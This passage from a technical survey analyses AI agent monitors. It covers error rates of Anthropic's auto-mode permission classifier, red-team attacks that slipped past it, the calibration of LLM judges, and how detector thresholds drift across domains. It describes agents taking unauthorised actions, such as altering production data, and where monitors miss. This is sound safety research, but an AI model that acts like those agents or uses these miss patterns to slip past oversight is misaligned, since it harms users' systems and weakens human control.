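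| | False alarms, employees' tool calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives. It also clears about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught, and 4% of the data leaks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to prevent this, but the losses outweighed the gains.

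The 17% is imprecise. If it means 9 of 52, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for the first stage isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The sample is also too small to show whether the classifier misses some types of action more often than others.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 tool calls used to calculate the 0.4% false positive rate include those that the written rules let through. If they do, the rate among actions that reach the classifier is higher. For example, it would be 0.8% if half of the calls skipped the classifier.

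### How often a block is right

The share of correct blocks depends on how common harmful actions are, and Anthropic has not published that figure. The table applies the March rates for overeager actions (an FPR of 0.4% and an FNR of 17%) to 100,000 actions under two assumed base rates.

| | 1 harmful action in 1,000 | 1 harmful action in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 83 | 830 |
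| Benign actions blocked | 400 | 396 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 17% | 68% |

The same classifier is therefore wrong in five out of six blocks for one user and one out of three for another. Anthropic accepts the extra misses from the second stage because, with the first stage alone, only 1% of blocks would be correct at the lower base rate and 10% at the higher one. The uncertainty about the FNR makes little difference here. At the lower base rate, the share of correct blocks stays between about 15% and 18% for any FNR from 9% to 30%.

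Counting blocks doesn't reveal the base rate either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, included a block. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without hindering legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the FPR is 0.4% and errors are independent, a session with 26 benign actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were harmful.

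### From employees to most users

Auto mode soon reached a much wider group of users than the March figures covered. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers, and a later update made it available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while non-interactive runs still started in Manual mode.

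The new users' traffic may well have a different FPR. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the repositories linked to it at the start of the session. It treats a company's other servers as external until someone lists them in the settings. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this information. A company with many unlisted servers would see more false alarms than one with a complete list, even if both did the same work.

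Anthropic has also changed the monitor since March, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier's default model and adding many rules about what to block. The March figures therefore describe an earlier classifier on a narrower range of traffic. The August announcement gives no new FPR, but it compares auto mode with manual approval in two ways and reports a retest against attacks.

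For the first comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' attention faded during sessions, and the share they caught fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so asking equally inattentive people to review what auto mode lets through would help little.

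The 11% miss rate applies to commands that Anthropic chose to be clearly dangerous. The testers were working on code that was not their own, so they may have been less careful than usual, which could have affected their rate. The study doesn't show how often either would have refused a harmless command.

The second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. It includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

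These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the stakes are high. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Such habits would give manual sessions more potential for serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good, so the gap may overstate the benefit of auto mode.

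Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the retest. Its staff inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to make the improvements, which would favour the new version.

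Apollo also withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version's miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new version's was 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kinds. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

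Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that the exercise left open for developers of such monitors, including what it means for a user to authorise an action, especially in a task that runs for days. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March also came from misjudging what the user had authorised.

### Later results by type of action

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later independent study, tested auto mode on more kinds of action. Its 682 coding tasks each carry a risk of one of eight types of harm. With auto mode on, the share of tasks that ended in harm ranged from 8.6% for privilege escalation (gaining more access rights than the task needs) to 19.2% for unwanted network traffic.

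These rates depend on both the agent and the classifier, since a task also ends safely if the agent never attempts anything harmful. Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and used GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, as the agent, so the results test auto mode's rules and prompts but not the version that Anthropic deploys. The rates correspond to 6 of 70 tasks and 10 of 52, a difference that could be due to chance.

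The differences between kinds of task are much larger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches of code, and deliberately left the target, scope or risk of each task unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tasks in November with a newer version, and added banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo, but proposed individual tool calls, some of which the agent's task authorized and some of which it did not.

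| Actions | Permitted actions blocked | Harmful or unauthorised actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' tool calls and overeager actions, March (Anthropic) | 0.4% | 17% |
| Unclear operations tasks, April (Ji and colleagues) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear operations tasks, November (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | 37% (19 of 52) | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Banking and Slack tasks, November (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | about 12% | not measured |
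| Tool calls outside coding, September (Sharma and colleagues) | 1.3–2.5% | not comparable |

The April figures cover only the 160 actions that reached the classifier. Another 93 were edits inside the project, which take the unchecked route. With these included, the miss rate was 81.0%. The formula for the whole system implies that about 36% of the unauthorised actions took the unchecked route.

A block multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by (1 − FNR) / FPR. For the March figures, this ratio is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 200. For the unclear operations tasks, it is about 0.9 in April and 1.3 in November, so a block there is hardly any evidence that the agent has exceeded its authority. If 1 in 100 actions were harmful, only about 1% of blocks on these tasks would be right, compared with 68% under the March rates.

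The contrast is partly due to how Anthropic built its datasets. Anthropic measured its FPR on everyday work, most of which is probably easy to recognise as harmless, and its FNR on actions that someone had objected to. The operations tasks test difficult cases for both rates. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary use, but a user who often gives vague instructions could see error rates closer to those on the operations tasks than to Anthropic's.

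The November sample is small, and the classifier's verdicts vary from run to run. It missed 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions in the original run, and 10 and 16 when Yang, Zhou and colleagues submitted the same actions two more times. Even so, they found a cause that explains most of the errors. Across the three coding agents they tested, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, a user might ask for old files to be deleted without mentioning that colleagues' files are off limits.

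Changing the threshold cannot make up for a restriction that the request leaves out. When the researchers added the missing restrictions to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. This is a best case, because the added sentences state the same rules the researchers used to decide which actions were permitted.

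## Sixteen language-model judges scoring five kinds of agent failure

Auto mode's classifier answers yes or no, while other monitors give each case a severity score and let the operator choose the threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how well 16 language models, or "judges", score five types of failure by coding agents. The researchers told each judge which type to look for, so router errors did not affect the results.

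### Five rubrics for one scale

The five types are exposed credentials, exposed personal data, deletions the user didn't authorise, failures to follow instructions, and a broad category of safety and security issues, such as vulnerable code. To make the test cases, a language model inserted a failure of a chosen type and severity into records of real coding sessions. A filter then removed implausible results, leaving 2,904 transcripts.

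A judge reads the whole transcript and a rubric for that type of failure, then gives a score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). Each rubric uses its own criteria, such as how many people could obtain a credential or whether anyone can reverse a deletion. Apollo Research adjusted the rubrics so that a given score represents comparable harm in every type.

A common scale lets an operator use one threshold for every kind of action. Watcher Live, Apollo Research's commercial monitor, covers 13 kinds of dangerous action and uses a default severity threshold of 6 for all of them. *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the monitor catches 92.9% of test actions with a severity of 8 to 10 and blocks none with a severity of 1 to 3. Those rates pool all 13 kinds, so they don't show whether a 6 means the same for a deletion as for a data leak.

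The reference scores in the July study also come from language models. A pipeline of several models, with access to what had been inserted, scored each transcript and then reviewed and corrected the result. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases. Even if those cases were spread evenly across the five kinds of failure, there would be only about 20 of each, too few to rule out a modest bias on one kind.

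Labels of this kind can inflate a judge's measured accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for others. Models weaker than the one that supplied the key looked more accurate than they were, because they shared some of its mistakes. The July results are therefore best read as a measure of agreement with the pipeline. The inserted failures also don't show how often each type or severity occurs in real use, and only 45 transcripts have a reference score of 10.

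### Lenient and severe judges

Apollo Research describes two transcripts on which the judges disagreed. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to production data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a shared configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design.

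| Judge | Production run (reference score 8) | Public token (reference score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If scores of 6 or above triggered an alarm, GPT-5.5 would flag both transcripts and Sonnet 4.6 would flag neither. No threshold would separate the transcripts for either judge, because each judge gave both the same score. These examples are more extreme than the overall results, but the same tendencies appear there. Claude models often identify a violation and then discount it because the work seems local or internal, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 do this least.

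The study measures accuracy in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if a judge puts the transcripts in the same order as the reference scores. The mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between a judge's scores and the reference scores. Across all failure types combined, Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation of any single judge (0.90), and GPT-5.5 had the lowest error (0.90 points).

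### Accuracy by type of failure

A single judge's rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between failure types, and its error by up to about 0.9 points. Nearly every judge did best on deletions, and most did worst on failures to follow instructions. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), a follow-up with 1,094 transcripts, gives the figures by type for three judges. Each cell shows the mean absolute error, then the rank correlation.

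| Type of failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 0.41 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| Personal data | 0.61 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.89 | 1.07 / 0.80 |
| Credentials | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.87 | 1.05 / 0.84 |
| Instructions | 1.39 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.82 | 1.30 / 0.57 |
| Safety and security | 1.42 / 0.83 | 1.15 / 0.77 | 1.51 / 0.72 |

Sonnet 4.6's error on safety and security issues is three and a half times its error on deletions. Better ranking also doesn't always come with lower error. GPT-5.4 is better at ranking credential failures than instruction failures, but its scores are closer to the reference for instruction failures.

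The mean absolute error doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. If the error is 1.4 points, every score could be 1.4 too low, which an operator can correct by adding 1.4, or the scores could scatter on both sides of the reference, which adding a constant can't fix. Neither publication gives the average signed error for each type.

*AutoMonitor-Bench*, which asked 22 models for yes-or-no verdicts, does show that the direction of a monitor's errors can depend on the type of failure. When the models had to quote evidence, they missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more harmless replies. On sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to fit a hint in the prompt, they raised few false alarms but missed many cases. A single threshold for both types would have to account for too many false alarms on safety violations and too many missed cases of sycophancy.

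### What averaging can and cannot remove

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently did better than running one model several times. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had an error of 0.85 points, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. The highest rank correlation for three judges was 0.92. The researchers chose and evaluated these combinations on the same data, so the figures are an upper bound on the benefit.

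Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula that explains why averaging helps and where it stops. If k estimates have the same bias b and variance V, and their errors have a correlation of γ, then

mean squared error of the average = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Running the same judge again reduces its random variation but not its bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) points out that scoring more cases doesn't remove the bias either. With different judges, b becomes the average of their biases, so a lenient judge can partly offset a severe one.

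The two transcripts above show both outcomes. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give the public token an average score of 3.7, which is 1.7 points too high. Their individual scores are off by 2.3 points on average, so some of their errors cancel. They give the production run an average of 6, which is 2 points too low. All three scored it too low, so no errors cancel and their individual scores are also off by 2 points on average. Averaging also can't correct the scores for a type of failure that every judge underrates.

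The correlation between judges' errors, γ, also limits how much adding judges helps. It reached 0.78 between Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At γ = 0.78, a second judge reduces the variance by 11%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 22%. At γ = 0.4, the reductions are 30% and 60%. This favours combining judges from different providers, as all the best combinations did. However, the reference scores also came from several models, so a mixed panel may do well partly because it resembles the process that produced them. Mistakes in the reference scores also inflate the measured correlations, because each mistake shifts every judge's error in the same direction.

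Tests against human labels are less encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which 100 people had answered each question. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)γ), where k is the number of judges and γ is the average correlation, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

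Using judges from different providers hardly helped in that test. The average correlation was 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. However, the test used right-or-wrong answers, so one judge's leniency could not offset another's severity as it can with scores from 1 to 10.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on tasks of this kind. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Ranking judges by individual accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a panel, and it may get worse as models improve, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

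### When a correct ranking is enough

An operator might object that none of this matters for an alarm, which depends only on whether a case scores above the threshold. If a judge ranks cases correctly, the operator can move the threshold until the right ones raise an alarm.

When a monitor uses one score and one threshold, halving every score and the threshold leaves the alarms unchanged. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same holds for any strictly increasing function T applied to both the score s and the threshold t, because T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t. But the threshold has to change with the scores. An operator who replaces a severe judge with a lenient one and keeps the threshold at 7 will get fewer alarms, even if both judges rank cases identically.

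The argument also requires the same function for every case, which fails when a judge is too lenient on one type and too severe on another. Take four invented cases, with an alarm at 7 or above:

| Case | True severity | Judge's score | Should raise an alarm | Raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential A | 8 | 5 | yes | no |
| Credential B | 4 | 2 | no | no |
| Deletion C | 6 | 8 | no | yes |
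| Deletion D | 3 | 6 | no | no |

The judge ranks both pairs correctly, so its rank correlation is 1 within each type, but it is 0 across all four cases. The only alarm is false, and any threshold low enough to catch credential A also flags both deletions. A review queue has the same problem, since a reviewer with time for two cases should read A and C, but the judge scores C and D highest.

Separate thresholds of 5 for credentials and 9 for deletions would fix the alarms but not the queue, which needs scores that are comparable across types. To fix the queue, the operator has to recalibrate each type separately, raising a credential score of 5 to 8 and lowering a deletion score of 8 to 6.

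Real judges are much less miscalibrated than this. Opus 4.8 could not reach a rank correlation of 0.90 over all five types if its scores for different types were offset this much. A smaller offset still matters for cases near the threshold. If a judge scores one type a point too low, an alarm set to trigger at 7 misses every case of that type that should have scored 7.

A change to the prompt can cause such offsets. When Apollo Research replaced the rubric with an instruction to use judgment, the average rank correlation within types changed by only 0.003, but the mean absolute error rose by 0.08 points. The error rose by 0.18 for deletions and 0.02 for personal data, though figures for single types are noisier than the average. Some increase was to be expected because the same rubrics had guided the reference scores. An operator who checked only the ranking within each type would have missed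 the increase.

### The same risk with different remedies

Even a score that is calibrated for every type may not tell an operator what to do. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two AI agents that each have an 82% chance of failing if they continue. A stronger model could still rescue one task, but the other is already beyond saving. Handing over is worth the cost only in the first case. The decision depends on the difference

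τ = expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the agent continues,

and the probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks through text commands. They replayed each run to the same point several times and tried every option: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed across the whole range of scores.

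Recalibrating the agent's confidence score with a standard method cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret, the value lost compared with the best option, stayed at 0.318. A predictor trained on the value of intervening had a regret of 0.09, compared with 0.51 for one trained on failure with the same inputs and type of model.

The researchers then ran 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller that relied on the failure score handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. The benefit depends on having a useful intervention. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions where the only intervention was having the same model check its own answer.

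The same distinction applies to a queue of agent failures. Publishing a key and deleting a database that has no backup can both deserve a 9 for severity. Only the published key is urgent, because somebody can still revoke it, whereas a reviewer may be unable to do anything about the database.

### Combining monitors of different things

Apollo Research's judges all estimate the same quantity, the severity of one type of failure, so averaging their scores makes sense. An operator who runs a separate monitor for each type has to combine estimates of different quantities, because one session can contain several types of failure. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier theory of how to combine such estimates for autonomous machines. It studies a simulated car and an underwater vehicle whose controllers are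 provably safe as long as certain assumptions hold, such as assumptions about where the vehicle starts and how it moves. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption holds.

If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly fails, the chance that both hold is 0, which is the product of the two estimates, while their average is 0.5. The product had a calibration error of 0.087 for the car and 0.109 for the underwater vehicle when predicting whether both assumptions held, compared with 0.349 and 0.212 for a weighted average.

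Combining calibrated monitors does not guarantee a calibrated result. Suppose the monitors' outputs M₁ and M₂ are never off by more than e₁ and e₂. If the assumptions are independent given the combined score, and under some further conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, for errors of moderate size, the calibration error of the product is at most

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

With errors of up to 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each monitor, the bound is about 19 points.

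For agent failures, the relevant probability is that at least one has occurred. If the types of failure are independent and monitor i gives probability pᵢ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With one monitor at 90% and four at 10%, the formula gives 93%, while the average is 26%. But Apollo Research's types overlap, since an exposed credential is also a security issue. If two monitors each output 50% because of the same suspicious command, the true chance of a failure may be 50%, but the formula gives 75%.

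An operator can avoid assuming independence by fitting the combination to cases where the monitors' outputs and the true outcomes are known. A logistic regression fitted this way reduced the calibration error to 0.049 for the car and 0.070 for the underwater vehicle. This method requires outputs from all the monitors on the same cases, so the operator can no longer tune each monitor separately on its own cases.

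## Detector thresholds moved to new domains and to real user traffic

An operator sets a monitor's threshold on one collection of cases and then applies it to others. Google researchers found that one threshold gave very different error rates on different kinds of traffic. These error rates don't show whether the detector has lost the ability to tell harmful cases from benign ones or only needs a new threshold. Several studies from 2026 measure these two problems separately.

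### One compliance probe in 20 domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits detectors that check text against written rules, such as data protection law, health privacy law and the content policies of online platforms. The audit uses a simple probe built from a language model's average activations on texts that follow a rule and its average on texts that break one. The probe scores a new text by its position along the line between the two averages.

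The researchers fitted this probe separately in 20 domains and set each threshold so that 5% of compliant cases would raise an alarm. They then applied each domain's probe and threshold to the other 19 domains, for 380 ordered pairs. They measured how well the probes ranked cases with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

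| | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 for every pair |
| FPR of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| FPR of a threshold set to catch 95% of violations | 27.7% | mean 34.7%, 77–94% at the 95th percentile |
| Expected calibration error | 0.023 | 0.156 on average, 0.40 at the 95th percentile |

The move hardly worsens the ranking, and it doesn't affect the typical threshold much either. But in the worst 5% of pairs, the false positive rate is at least five times what the operator intended. Average results hide these failures: with a threshold midway between the two classes, mean accuracy falls only from 90.3% to 88.0%, but accuracy in the worst pairs is 55.6%, close to guessing.

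Some of the spread is sampling error, because each domain's test set has only 16 to 100 pairs of texts. In the smallest domain, one false alarm raises the measured false-alarm rate by 6 percentage points. In the largest, with about 100 compliant cases to set the threshold and 100 to test it, chance would rarely push the measured rate above 11%, so it cannot explain rates near 30% there.

The ranking carries over so well because the 20 probes are nearly identical. One probe fitted to all the domains together had an AUROC of 0.953, and 0.955 when the rule was deleted from the text, leaving only the scenario. The probe therefore seems to respond to a general sign that a text describes wrongdoing, whatever the rule. Lawful cases in one domain may show more of that sign than lawful cases in another, which would shift all of a domain's scores up or down without changing their order.

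A threshold can also end up too high. The guard models in the audit caught only 8% to 22% of the compliance violations at their default thresholds, although several were good at scoring violations higher than non-violations. Qwen3Guard, for example, had an AUROC of 0.908. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, was 0.16. Resetting its threshold on ten labelled pairs from each domain raised the F1 score to 0.80.

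### How a shift leaves the ranking intact

Suppose the scores of compliant cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of violations follow the same curve centred on 2.35. The AUROC is then 0.952, the same as for the probe above. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of compliant cases and 76% of violations.

In a second domain, every score is higher by an amount δ. If a violation outscored a compliant case before, it still does, so the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold has not moved, and the false positive rate becomes

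FPR = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shift δ, in standard deviations | AUROC | FPR | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.952 | 0.4% | 38% |
| 0 | 0.952 | 5% | 76% |
| 0.17 | 0.952 | 7% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.952 | 26% | 96% |

A shift of about a sixth of a standard deviation reproduces the audit's median result, and a shift of one standard deviation comes close to its worst 5% of results. An operator would soon notice an upward shift because it causes many false alarms. A downward shift is easier to miss because it makes false alarms rarer, even as it halves the share of violations caught.

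The shift also changes how likely a violation is at a given score. If violations and compliant cases are equally common, a score of 1.645 means a 75% chance of a violation in the first domain. In the second domain, where scores are shifted up by one standard deviation, the same score means a 22% chance. Testing both domains together would hardly reveal the problem, because the AUROC of an equal mixture is still 0.93.

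Real score distributions can change in spread as well as centre. Shire and Kim (2026) measured both effects in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds for an FPR of 1%, then updated the language model under the probe while keeping the prompts, probe and thresholds the same. In the worst of 18 tests, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058.

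They then tried to calculate the new FPR from just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores after the update. In a larger set of 63 tests, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90% of the time. In the 22 tests where the FPR had really changed, it was that close 77% of the time. So changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explain most of the change in FPR, but not all of it. In the nine tests where they reset the threshold using stored benign prompts, the FPR returned to its target without any new labels.

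### When the ranking fails too

Resetting a threshold helps only if harmful cases still tend to score higher than harmless ones. Sadhu and colleagues found that a probe fitted only to safety data, such as toxic chat messages, ranked compliance cases no better than chance (AUROC 0.55). A probe fitted only to compliance data also ranked safety cases no better than chance (AUROC 0.48).

Harder cases can have a similar effect within one family. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on closely matched pairs. Even with thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the error was 23% to 33%. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), probes moved between benchmarks of requests that include an image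 had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67. Many of those benchmarks can be solved from the image alone or the wording alone, so a probe may have learned a shortcut that doesn't work on the next benchmark.

An operator who sees a bad error rate in a new domain therefore needs some labelled cases of both classes to tell which problem it is. Benign cases alone are enough to reset the FPR, but not to check whether the detector still catches anything.

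### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Developers often set thresholds on curated prompts, which are easy to obtain and known to be harmless. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how such thresholds behave on prompts from real users. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied these thresholds to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations.

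The study tests each of five detectors on four open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024. MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe use a model's internal signals, such as its activations. The fifth measures perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under the model. The table gives the false positive rates on ToxicChat.

| FPR on ToxicChat (%), target 5% | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
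|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

The rate exceeds the target in 19 of the 20 combinations, and also in 19 of 20 on WildChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the result.

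The small number of calibration prompts explains part of the high FPRs, but their source mattered more. A threshold set to flag 5% of 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so another 200 prompts could easily have produced a different threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, if Dolly and the real prompts came from the same distribution, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher. They also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, which gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold.

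One reason MTK and the linear probe overshot is that their benign reference examples included other Dolly prompts, so they gave low scores to anything resembling Dolly. A threshold set on those scores was too low for other prompts. Perplexity uses no reference examples and still overshot on all four models, so curated prompts must also differ from real ones in other ways.

Setting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts largely eliminated false alarms, and no combination had a false-alarm rate above 7.2% on other ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. This supports the approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which set its refusal rate on WildChat.

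With the higher thresholds, the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The probe was the same, but its earlier detection rates came from a threshold that flagged about one in six to one in five benign ToxicChat prompts, which few operators would accept. A published detection rate is therefore of little use unless the false positive rate reported with it was measured on realistic traffic.

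Real traffic used to set a threshold also has to match the kind of text the detector will screen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors that screen text for hidden instructions before an AI agent reads it. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. On the benign outputs of agents' tools, such as a confirmation that a password has changed, it flagged 30.1% in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. A detector's rank by false positive rate on one agent benchmark predicted its rank on the other fairly well, but its false positive rate on ordinary text predicted neither. A threshold set on real emails would therefore be of little use for tool outputs.

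### Three questions about an alarm threshold

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) divides the problem into three questions: whether there are enough benign cases to set a threshold, whether the detector separates harmful from benign cases at that threshold, and whether the threshold carries over to new cases. Gao applied these questions to probes in four settings. The first probe recognises high-stakes requests, and the second predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The third predicts whether an agent in AgentDojo will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output, and the fourth predicts whether an agent in ST-WebAgentBench will fail a task in a web application.

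In this study, "benign" means that the event the probe looks for did not occur. Gao set each threshold for 95% confidence that the false positive rate (FPR) would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%.

| Setting | Benign cases for setting the threshold | AUROC | 5% limit: FPR / detected | 10% limit: FPR / detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
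| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| Web tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The web tasks had too few benign cases to set a usable threshold. Gao's method needs at least 29 for the 10% limit and 59 for the 5% limit, but only 23 were available. No finite threshold could meet the requirement, so the probe never raised an alarm and its FPR was zero. Listing that FPR beside the others in a results table would misleadingly make the probe look like the best monitor of the four.

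The probe for high-stakes requests has the highest AUROC but detects only half of its targets at the 5% FPR limit. One reason is that, with only 69 benign cases, the method has to set the threshold at the highest benign score, which puts the FPR well below the limit. More benign cases would allow a lower threshold. They would help less with refusals, where 372 cases were available and even an ordinary 5% threshold, without the 95% guarantee, caught only 75% of targets. For refusals, the scores of the two classes overlap too much in the range where the threshold has to be. AUROC doesn't reveal this because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use.

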